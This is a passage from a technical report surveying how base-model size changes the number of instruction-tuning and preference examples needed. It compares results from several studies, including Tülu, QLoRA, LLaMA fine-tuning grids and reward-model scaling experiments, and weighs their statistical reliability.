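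The 2021 and 2022 collections differed in more than the number of tasks. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each collection and tested it on MMLU without worked examples. It scored 41.4 with the 2021 data and 50.3 with the 2022 data. When they removed the newer collection's reversed tasks, in which the model is given an answer and has to write the question, the score dropped to 41.7. Guessing would score about 25, so even with the 2021 data the model was well above chance on an unfamiliar test. T5 also has a different architecture from the models that Wei and colleagues used.

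The threshold somewhere above 8 billion parameters therefore applied to one combination of data, base model and test. There is little reason to expect a single minimum size for instruction tuning to work.

Very small models with little pretraining may still benefit less from instruction data. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) pretrained models of 100 million and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, meant to approximate what a 10-year-old has encountered. They then instruction-tuned the models on telephone conversations, on questions and answers about encyclopedia articles, or on both. Instruction tuning improved results slightly when the models were trained further on each test task, but gave no consistent benefit without that training.

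Even the small benefit is uncertain. On every task at least one tuned version beat the untuned model, but each model had five tuned versions, and the best of five will often win by luck. The tests run without further training covered skills such as grammar and world knowledge rather than conversation, which the tuning targeted, so they could have missed an improvement there. And because the models were both small and lightly pretrained, the result can't show whether tuning requires a minimum model size or a minimum amount of pretraining.

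### Gains on tests of knowledge and skill

In 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of strong open base models in four sizes. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned all four on the same mixture of about 490,000 examples, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. They called the tuned models Tülu. The third version of this recipe appears earlier in this report. The table shows scores before and after tuning.

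| Size | MMLU | School mathematics | Hard reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.5 → 44.8 | 10.0 → 25.0 | 33.0 → 38.5 | 20.5 → 29.1 |
| 13B | 42.3 → 49.3 | 14.5 → 40.5 | 39.3 → 43.3 | 28.6 → 35.9 |
| 30B | 54.6 → 57.7 | 36.0 → 53.0 | 49.5 → 51.9 | 42.8 → 48.0 |
| 65B | 58.7 → 59.2 | 50.0 → 59.0 | 58.1 → 54.4 | 46.9 → 49.4 |

Larger models scored higher after tuning on every test, but they generally gained less. On MMLU the total gain shrank from 13.3 points to 0.5, and on hard reasoning the largest model lost 3.7 points. Mathematics is a partial exception, because the 13-billion-parameter model gained the most. The largest model still had room to improve on MMLU, since GPT-4 scored 82.4 on the same questions. It seems more likely that the tuning data added little to what the model already knew about the subjects tested.

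The table also shows that after 490,000 examples, the smallest model scored 44.8 on MMLU, just above the untuned 13-billion-parameter model and about 10 points below the untuned 30-billion-parameter one. It would need more than 490,000 examples of this kind to match the 30-billion-parameter model, if it could do so at all.

Wang and colleagues later added two Llama 2 models, which Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens instead of the 1 trillion used for the smaller LLaMA models. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 happened to score nearly the same as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on four of the tests.

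| Test | LLaMA 13B, untuned | Gain | Llama 2 7B, untuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 7.0 | 41.8 | 7.4 |
| School mathematics | 14.5 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 25.0 |
| Hard reasoning | 39.3 | 4.0 | 39.3 | 4.9 |
| Coding | 28.6 | 7.3 | 26.8 | 7.1 |

The two models' gains were also nearly the same, even though one is about twice the size of the other. The total gain may therefore depend more on what a base model can already do than on its parameter count. This is only one pair of models, but the result agrees with the multimodal scaling law, in which size had almost no effect once the formula included the base model's benchmark scores.

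Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, found the same shrinking gains with other data. They tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters on each of eight datasets, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen base model at low numerical precision. Five datasets raised the smallest model's MMLU score, and three raised the 13-billion-parameter model's. Only one, a version of the 2022 Flan collection, raised the scores of the two largest models. Its benefit fell from 9.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 0.5 at 65 billion.

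Some of the gain on such tests comes from learning the question format. *QA-LoRA* (2023) reports MMLU scores for LLaMA models before and after QLoRA tuning on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. With no worked examples in the prompt, tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 4.8 points and the 65-billion-parameter model's by 1.8. With five, the smaller model gained 2.1 points and the larger one lost 0.3. The worked examples had already shown the untuned models the answer format. Wang and colleagues used no worked examples for MMLU, so their figures probably include some of this effect.

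### Gains in conversation

The same experiments gave different results on conversation. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned their best chat models, called Guanaco, on only about 9,000 examples of conversations written by volunteers. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 prompts against ChatGPT's. GPT-4 and human raters also compared the models' answers in pairs, which gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons against the lower-rated model.

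| Guanaco size | Score relative to ChatGPT | Elo, GPT-4 as judge | Elo, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87.0% | 879 | 1010 |
| 13B | 90.4% | 913 | 975 |
| 33B | 97.8% | 992 | 1009 |
| 65B | 99.3% | 1022 | 1023 |

The largest model should beat the smallest about 70% of the time according to GPT-4's ratings, but only 52% of the time according to the human ratings. With only 80 prompts, the human ratings are noisy, as the low placing of the 13-billion-parameter model suggests. GPT-4's preference for the larger models is better established, because its ratings showed a similar gap on a second set of 953 prompts. It's unclear whether people shared that preference, and GPT-4 agreed only weakly with the majority of human raters on individual answers.

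The training settings also differed by model size, which adds some further doubt. Dettmers and colleagues halved the learning rate and doubled the batch size for the two largest models, so these models made half as many updates from the same examples. If that was too little training, the true advantage of size is larger than the table shows.

The choice of dataset mattered more than size. The smallest Guanaco model scored 87.0% of ChatGPT's total, while a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on Alpaca scored 70.7%. A model of the same size tuned on the Flan data scored 48.4%, even though those data had given the best MMLU results. Wang and colleagues found much the same on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

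| Tuning data | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users shared online | 62.4 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Full Tülu mixture | 48.6 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Human-written part of the mixture | 28.7 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 43.4 |

Within each row, the largest model scores 11 to 15 points higher than the smallest. At every size, the top row scores at least 30 points higher than the bottom row. Part of that difference comes from the judge's preference for long, varied answers, which gave datasets with such answers a large advantage. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. Size made almost no difference when models were trained to give very short answers. With the Flan data, the 7-billion-parameter model won 3.1% of comparisons and the 13-billion-parameter model won 3.2%.

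Wang and colleagues did not test the untuned models on AlpacaEval, because they could hardly follow instructions without careful prompting. The total gain in conversation is therefore unknown, but it probably grows with model size. If untuned models of every size would win very few comparisons, the gain is close to the tuned score, which is higher for larger models. This would help explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Wang and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most from tuning, whereas Solaiman and Dennison, who tuned on 80 question-answer pairs, conclude that large ones do. On MMLU, a large base model starts with a high score and has less to learn from the tuning data. On questions that call for a particular kind of answer, base models of all sizes start badly, and the large ones have more ability for tuning to bring out.

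### A better base model or more imitation data

By 2023 many developers were tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this worked by tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations on many subjects.

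Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But adding more imitation data soon stopped raising their ratings, and scores on tests of knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers of open models would gain more from improving the base model than from collecting more imitation data.

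They attribute the high ratings to style. After tuning on 20 million tokens, GPT-4 judged 99% of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% for the untuned model. The answers sounded like ChatGPT's but were less accurate, and crowd workers without expertise often missed the errors. The human raters in the Guanaco study may also have missed errors, which would help explain why they saw so little difference between the 7- and 65-billion-parameter models.

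For two reasons, the case for a better base model is weaker than the conclusion suggests. First, the 1.5-billion-parameter model is GPT-2, while the 7-billion-parameter model is from LLaMA, a newer family with far more pretraining, so only the comparison between the two LLaMA models isolates size. Second, whether imitation data failed depended on what it covered. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge about the kinds of subjects found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT itself scored 31.

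| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

After tuning on the targeted questions, the 7-billion-parameter model outscored the untuned model nearly twice its size. The larger model gained more, 7 points compared with 5, contrary to the pattern on MMLU. Larger models may already store more of the facts and need only to learn to give them in the short form the test requires. Both models did worse after tuning on the broad conversations, apparently because these taught a form of answer that did not suit the test.

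### Rewording the instruction

A model's score before tuning can depend heavily on how the request is worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured this for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Choi asked each model to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using ten different wordings of the task, then tuned the models with LoRA on the same 10,000 examples and repeated the test. The models' developers had already tuned them to follow instructions, so "before tuning" here means before the LoRA tuning.

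The main score measures how well a model ranks passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten wordings. The figures for the tuned models are for the shorter of Choi's two main training instructions.

| Size | Mean score before | Mean score after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.091 | 0.027 |
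| 4B | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 8B | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Before the extra tuning, the largest model varied about a seventh as much as the smallest. Tuning made the two smaller models much steadier, but the change for the largest was too small to distinguish from chance. With a longer training instruction, the largest model's sensitivity rose slightly instead, but again not reliably. Before tuning, Mistral-7B had a sensitivity of 0.017 and Gemma-2-9B 0.009, so size is not the only influence. Here, too, the smaller models gained more in their mean scores, but after 10,000 examples the smallest model still scored well below the 4-billion-parameter model without them.

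Measurements of total gain are less reliable when scores are sensitive to wording. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.28 after tuning with one wording but by only 0.07 with another, so a researcher who tried a single wording could have misjudged its gain by a factor of four. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Since even the small model's lowest gain was above this range, the small model gained more here regardless of the wording.

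## Experiments that vary model size and number of examples together

To measure how model size affects both the number of examples needed and the gain from each doubling of the data, researchers have to tune every model size on every amount of data. Tuning several models on one dataset gives their scores at only one amount of data, while tuning one model on several amounts gives its gain per doubling but no other model's gain to compare it with.

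In a grid of model sizes and example counts, following one model as its data grow shows the gain from each doubling of the data. To compare how many examples different models need, one picks a score and finds how many examples each model takes to reach it. This works only if the models' score ranges overlap. Otherwise, the grid gives only a lower bound on how many examples the larger model saves.

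### A grid for mathematics

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on separate datasets for mathematics, coding and conversation. They used each dataset in full and also cut it to a quarter, a sixteenth, a 64th and a 256th of its size. Every model made three passes over its data, with the same learning rate and batch size. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school word problems:

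| Mathematics examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.7 | 18.4 | 29.2 |
| 1,720 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 44.6 |
| 6,883 | 35.9 | 43.0 | 54.6 |
| 27,535 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 56.1 |
| 110,142 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 57.9 |

Each row has four times as many examples as the one above, which is two doublings. Between 430 and 6,883 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 35.9 − 12.7 = 23.2 points over four doublings, or 5.8 points per doubling. The same calculation for the other models and for the upper half of the range gives:

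| Gain per doubling | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 to 6,883 examples | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 6,883 to 110,142 examples | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

So the three models gained about equally from the early doublings, and the largest gained least from the later ones.

The 33-billion-parameter model needed an estimated 1,500 examples to reach a score of 43, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 25,700. The larger model passed 43 somewhere between 430 examples, where it scored 29.2, and 1,720 examples. It gained 7.7 points per doubling over that range, so if the gain was even, it needed (43.0 − 29.2) / 7.7 = 1.8 doublings beyond 430. The same method gives the estimate for the smaller model, which passed 43 between 6,883 and 27,535 examples. The table repeats this for a lower and a higher score.

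| Score | 7B | 13B | 33B | Saving, 33B against 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2 | 3,400 | 2,000 | 430 | 8× |
| 43.0 | 25,700 | 6,900 | 1,500 | 17× |
| 49.1 | 110,000 | 35,400 | 3,200 | 34× |

The saving grows with the target score because the small model improved more slowly at higher scores. It can't be calculated above 49.1 because the 7-billion-parameter model never scored higher. These savings are much smaller than the roughly 200-fold saving that the fitted law for translation loss would give for the same difference in model size.

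Sampling noise limits the precision of these estimates. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is about 1.4 points for a score near 43 and about 0.5 points for a gain per doubling averaged over four doublings. The early gains of 5.8, 6.2 and 6.3 are therefore indistinguishable, while the later gains of 3.3 and 0.8 are clearly different. The number of examples needed to reach a given score is most uncertain where the curve is flat. At a score of 49.1, the 13-billion-parameter model was gaining only 1.4 points per doubling, so changing the score by one standard error shifts the estimate of 35,400 examples to about 18,000 or 71,000.

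The choice of training examples adds more noise. Dong and colleagues repeated only one recipe with different random samples, and its mathematics scores varied by up to 0.7 points. In that recipe, the model trained first on the full mathematics and code datasets, and only a small part of the later training data was resampled, so scores from runs on 430 examples probably vary more.

The late flattening may be due to a lack of new questions. The 110,142 examples are different solutions to only about 7,500 questions. A random quarter of the examples probably covers most of the questions, so the last two doublings mainly added new solutions to old ones. The largest model might have kept improving if it had received new questions. Meta also pretrained that model on more text than the two smaller ones, so its advantage may not come entirely from size.

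### Power laws with larger gains for larger models

Raghavendra and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on up to 7,500 GSM8K problems, and separately on up to 5,000 examples from Conifer, a dataset of instructions with many constraints. They tested the second group on IFEval. To each model's scores they fitted

P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and a is the score the formula gives after one example. A larger b means slower improvement. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/b).

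For Llama 2 7B on mathematics, a was 4.92 and b was 6.11. The predicted score at 1,000 examples is 4.92 × 1,000^(1/6.11), or 15.2, and another 1,000 examples multiply it by 1.12, which adds 1.8 points. The fitted values for the other models give:

| Model | Mathematics at 1,000 examples | Gain from doubling | IFEval at 1,000 examples | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.2 | 1.8 | 34.9 | 2.6 |
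| Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 2.7 | 45.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.9 | 6.4 | 60.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 4.7 | 55.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.7 | 5.5 | 67.9 | 4.1 |

Within each family, larger models gain more points each time the number of examples doubles. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that larger and better base models "scale even better during post-training".

Most of this effect comes from the larger models' higher scores. In percentage terms, doubling the number of examples raised the Llama 2 mathematics scores by 12%, 10% and 11% in order of model size, and the Llama 3 scores by 10% and 8%. The formula multiplies a score by a fixed factor, so a model that starts higher must gain more points unless its b is much larger.

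It also has no ceiling, so for Llama 2 70B it predicts a mathematics score of 100% at about 31,000 examples and more than 100% after that. The real curve has to bend before then. In the LLaMA grid, the largest model's curve bent after about 7,000 examples, which is near the end of the range that Raghavendra and colleagues tested.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. On school mathematics, larger models seem to gain at least as much as smaller ones from the first few thousand examples, and less from the tens of thousands after that. The evidence for the early gains is weaker for the largest models, because Raghavendra and colleagues ran few experiments at 70 billion parameters and used larger batches for them.

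The exponents for IFEval are too uncertain to show an effect of model size. Doubling the number of examples raised Llama 3 8B's score by 5.3% and Llama 3 70B's by 6.0%, but a separate fit for the 8B model on the same task also gave 6.0%. The choice of data mattered more. With Dolly, a dataset of everyday questions and answers that rarely include constraints, doubling the number of examples raised Llama 3 8B's score by only 3.3%.

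### Coding and conversation

In the coding part of their grid, Dong and colleagues used between 78 and 20,022 examples and tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The 33-billion-parameter model scored 18.6 with 312 examples, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.4 with all 20,022, about 64 times as many. Over the whole range, each doubling of the number of examples added an average of 1.6 points for the smallest model, 1.0 for the middle one and 1.6 for the largest.

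With so few problems, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly the improvement from two doublings. The true saving could plausibly be tenfold or several hundredfold. The paper also gives two different scores, 18.4 and 17.1, for the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on the full coding dataset.

A large base model may also need few coding examples because tuning on other data brings out much of its coding ability. After tuning on conversations alone, some of which included code, the largest model scored 24.3 on HumanEval. Tuning on the full coding dataset instead gave 26.8, only 2.5 points more. For mathematics, the difference between the two kinds of tuning was 32 points.

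For conversation, the measure was MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 marks answers in multi-turn dialogues out of 10. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Conversation examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 2.30 |
| 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.24 | 5.99 |
| 5,378 | 5.61 | 5.66 | 6.17 |
| 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.03 | 6.66 |
| 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.63 |

The largest model scored higher with 1,344 examples than the smallest did with 86,060, but it did worst of all the models when each had only 336.

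The largest model's score of 2.30 counts against the idea that large base models need only a few hundred examples, but a shortage of conversations probably doesn't explain it. The same base model scored higher when tuned only on mathematics (3.18) or only on code (4.18), with far more examples but none from the conversation dataset. When Dong and colleagues mixed the 336 conversations with 430 mathematics and 78 coding examples, the largest model's score almost doubled to 4.58 and the usual order returned.

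The largest model may have trained too little on 336 examples. Three passes over 336 examples in batches of 16 come to 63 updates. If a larger model needs more updates than a small one at the same learning rate, the comparison at 336 examples puts it at a disadvantage. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest model did well on mathematics after only about 80 updates.

With the smallest amount of data, mixing also helped larger models more on mathematics. Adding the conversations and code to the 430 mathematics examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points, the 13-billion model's by 6.5 and the 33-billion model's by 7.3. With the full datasets, mixing slightly lowered the scores at all three sizes. Larger models may be better at using examples of one kind to improve at another, so they would need fewer of each. But the mixed runs also had more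 updates, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the added kinds of data from the effect of more training.

### Ten abilities in Chinese

In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues divided assistant behaviour more finely, into ten abilities including biology, history, creative writing, logical reasoning and ethics. They collected over 40,000 Chinese instructions covering these abilities. In their main grid, they tuned Chinese-LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on between 1 and 1,000 examples per ability, or 10 to 10,000 in total. Each model made at least 15 passes over its data, and they kept the version that did best on a validation set. Models tuned on small datasets were therefore less likely to receive too few updates than those in the LLaMA grid.

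Scores for coding, biology and history rose with both model size and the number of examples. Creative writing scores rose quickly with more examples, then levelled off. Scores for ethics and role-play stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Abilities that depend on academic knowledge improved most with model size.

The flat results may partly reflect the test. For open-ended tasks, Song and colleagues gave a model a point if it predicted a reference answer better than several deliberately damaged versions of that answer. They did not judge what the models wrote, so a base model might already pass this test for role-play while being unable to hold a conversation in character.

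They then tested two abilities that had responded differently, logical reasoning and continuing a novel, on newer base models.

| Base model | Examples for the novel task | Novel score | Examples for logic | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2,000 | 53 | 2,000 | 26 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 10,000 | 52 | 4,000 | 37 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 2,000 | 62 | 2,000 | 34 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2,000 | 37 | 2,000 | 25 |
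| Baichuan2 7B | 10,000 | 38 | 4,000 | 35 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 2,000 | 57 | 2,000 | 36 |

On logical reasoning, doubling the data improved a 7-billion-parameter model about as much as roughly doubling its size. On the novel task, five times the data did not improve the score, while the larger models scored 9 and 20 points higher.

With 100 test items, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 20-point difference is convincing on its own. The pattern is more believable because it appears in both families. But the larger models were trained on only one amount of data, so the table can't show whether extra logic examples would have helped them more or less than the small ones.

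Song and colleagues used the full 40,000 training examples only on 7-billion-parameter models, but their three base models differed greatly in ability. They compared the full set with 10,000 examples on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, Chinese-LLaMA rose from 34.6 to 37.6 and Baichuan2 from 42.2 to 46.6, but Qwen1.5, the strongest base model, only moved from 69.1 to 69.2. The larger set also had a different mix of abilities, so these results don't cleanly measure the gain per doubling of the data.

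### Does size save as many examples for style as for mathematics?

Models learn answer format from so few examples that a larger model can't reduce the number needed by much. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of their Llama 3 models into errors of format, calculation and reasoning. A correctly formatted answer worked through sub-questions and then gave the result after a fixed marker. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall as the data grew. One hundred was also the smallest number they tried, so the larger model could have needed 10 examples and the smaller one 90, but a difference of 80 examples hardly matters to anyone collecting data.

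Extra data seem unable to make up for size in the quality of conversation, as opposed to its format. On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.03 points from its last two doublings of the data, and it remained below the score that the 33-billion-parameter model reached with a 64th of the data. This is a saving of at least 64-fold, compared with 8- to 34-fold for mathematics. The ratio is large because the small model had almost stopped improving, as happened with LoRA in the translation experiments, so it does not show that size saves more examples for conversation. The novel-writing scores follow the same pattern.

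Model size and data can most clearly replace each other in mathematics, because small models keep improving over a long range of examples. According to the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B needs about 390 examples to match the mathematics score the 8-billion-parameter model reaches after 7,500, a 19-fold reduction. Following constraints looks more like mathematics than like conversation in this respect, since the larger model again needs about 390 examples to match the score the smaller one reaches after 5,000, a 13-fold reduction. Given the uncertainty in the curves, the two reductions may well be equal.

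Coding only partly fits this pattern. Small models' scores were still rising at 20,000 examples, as they were in mathematics, but conversation data alone brought out most of the largest model's coding ability.

### Better examples and larger datasets

All these figures depend on which examples the researchers used. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, developed a way to choose examples that cover many subjects and each teach the model a lot. To estimate how much an example teaches, they measured how far tuning lowers the model's loss on it and counted the skills it involves. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on either examples chosen this way or random examples from the same pool, then tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

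| Examples | Random choice | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 56.4 | 62.2 |
| 50,000 | 59.1 | 63.6 |
| 100,000 | 58.6 | 64.9 |

Increasing the number of random examples from 20,000 to 100,000 added 2.2 points, or about 1 point per doubling. Choosing 20,000 examples more carefully instead of at random added 5.8 points. A developer who compared a small model tuned on random examples with a large model tuned on chosen ones would mistakenly attribute some of the benefit of selection to model size.

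Wu and colleagues also built a grid from Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2-7B, with 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 chosen examples, and report behaviour similar to their main experiments. However, the middle model belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so differences between the models are not due to size alone. The grid also begins at 10,000 examples, and a strong base model might already behave like an assistant with far fewer.

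In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned a dozen base models on ten datasets and reported results mainly for ten of the models. All had between about 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test the effect of model size, but it does provide evidence about the gain from each doubling of the number of examples at one size. For three of the models, they compared 1,000 examples with 20,000, which is 4.3 doublings, and found no consistent advantage in accuracy for the larger amount.

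This seems to conflict with the steep gains in mathematics, where LLaMA 7B's score almost tripled between 430 and 6,883 examples. The results probably differ because Harada and colleagues tested each model on a broad set of benchmarks, and most of their datasets were relevant to only some of those benchmarks. Extra mathematics problems could raise a model's mathematics score without consistently improving its scores on general knowledge, coding and conversation. All three base models were also newer than LLaMA, and one, Qwen2.5, was much stronger, so it may have had less to learn from the data.

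Harada and colleagues also found that tuning helped most when the training text was already fairly predictable to the base model. If good answers are more predictable to stronger base models, those models may improve more from the same examples. Testing this would require repeating the comparison across model sizes.

### Dividing a budget between SFT and reinforcement learning

Developers also have to decide how many examples of each kind to collect. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, studied how this choice changes with model size. They trained Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models on budgets of up to 15,000 examples, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each budget for SFT and the rest for a second stage of either DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers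 to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Most models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and one Qwen 2.5 model had 14 billion. The tasks were mathematics, following constraints, summarisation and general helpfulness.

For each model and budget, Wang, Verma and colleagues recorded which splits scored within a given percentage of the best one. At a 10% tolerance, the acceptable splits for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The acceptable range generally widened with model size, with some exceptions such as mathematics, where it narrowed slightly at 14 billion parameters.

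Larger models therefore seem less sensitive to how developers divide the data, but this is partly because the tolerance is a percentage of each model's best score. Suppose a poor split lowers every model's score by 6 points. Under a 10% tolerance, a small model with a best score of 40 can lose only 4 points, so the split fails. A large model with a best score of 80 can lose 8, so the same split passes. Wang, Verma and colleagues make this point and find cases in which the range of acceptable splits no longer widens with model size when they define the tolerance differently. They do not claim that larger models are inherently less sensitive to the split.

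A developer can still try the five splits on a small model and use a middle value from the acceptable range on a larger one. In the study's runs from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the split chosen this way scored within 5% of the larger model's best in 94% of cases. The result doesn't show that the larger model needs a smaller budget.

The performance curves from Wang, Verma and colleagues bear more directly on whether larger base models need fewer examples, but they are least reliable at the small budgets that matter most to that question. Below 5,000 examples, scores were noisy and sometimes fell as the number of examples grew, particularly for small Llama models on constraint following and small Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics. The team left these budgets out of its scaling analysis. Yet large base models are supposed to need only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which is within the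 excluded range. If small models' scores also vary most there, comparing a single run of each size could greatly exaggerate or hide the saving in data.

Above 5,000 examples, the curves for different splits became steadier and moved closer together. Larger models did not always score higher. On helpfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on the reward model's scale before tuning and about 2.3 at the larger budgets, while the 3-billion-parameter model reached about 2.4. On summarisation, SFT first lowered and then raised the scores of Qwen models of every size. Wang, Verma and colleagues suggest that the scores fell at first because the Reddit posts in the dataset were unlike Qwen's pretraining text. If so, using a larger Qwen model would not prevent the early drop.

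Some of the instability may come from short training rather than from the number of examples. On most tasks, the models were trained with LoRA for one pass over the data, in batches of 16. A budget of 1,000 examples used entirely for SFT therefore gave about 63 updates, the same number as in the LLaMA conversation runs in which the largest model came last. When the number of passes is fixed, fewer examples mean fewer updates, so a model can appear to need more data when longer training on the same data would be enough.

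## Preference data and model size

Preference data affect an assistant less directly than instruction data do, because RLHF uses them to train a reward model, which then guides the training of the assistant, or policy. The size of either model can therefore matter. A larger reward model might learn to predict people's choices from fewer comparisons, and a larger policy might improve more, or less, under the same reward model. Researchers have to measure these two effects separately.

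### What a larger reward model is worth in comparisons

The earliest measurement comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 64,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons, then checked how often each model picked the summary a labeller had preferred. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

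Doubling the model size therefore had the same effect as 1.8 / 1.1 = 1.64 doublings of the data, or about three times as many comparisons. Both figures are averages over the whole experiment, so they don't show whether the 13-billion-parameter model gained more or less from each doubling of the data than the 160-million-parameter model did.

The larger reward model was better at fine distinctions. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The most a model could agree with labellers here is about 79% of the time, by the calculation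 used earlier for InstructGPT's labellers.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar experiment on conversations at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted mostly with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two replies at each turn. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both size and data. For the comparisons about helpfulness they fitted

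accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 point, almost the same as for the summaries. Doubling the size adds only 0.5 points, so it is worth 2^(0.007/0.015), or 1.4, times as many comparisons instead of three.

The gap widens with larger differences in size. Going from 7 to 33 billion parameters would cut the comparisons needed by a factor of 2 under Bai and colleagues' formula and by a factor of 13 under the summarisation averages, though the second figure is an extrapolation beyond the largest model tested. In the LLaMA mathematics grid, the same step reduced the data needed by a factor of 8 to 34.

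Part of the disagreement seems to come from the comparisons. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the summarisation data, accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted the results. They suspect this is related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. The average of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore combine one steep stretch with flatter ones.

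The formula for conversations also assumes that model size and the number of comparisons do not interact, so each doubling of the comparisons adds the same accuracy at every model size, as in the additive laws for fine-tuning loss. The accuracy measurements for different amounts of data came from successive stages of a single pass through the comparisons at a fixed learning rate, not from separate runs on datasets of different sizes.

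A larger reward model can also reduce the data needed by handling a mixture of aims better, which this exchange rate does not capture. Bai and colleagues used separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and avoiding harm, and a model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other. When they gave the harm comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest. Larger policies were also less sensitive to how a budget was split between SFT and DPO.

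### Does the gain per doubling shrink as reward models grow?

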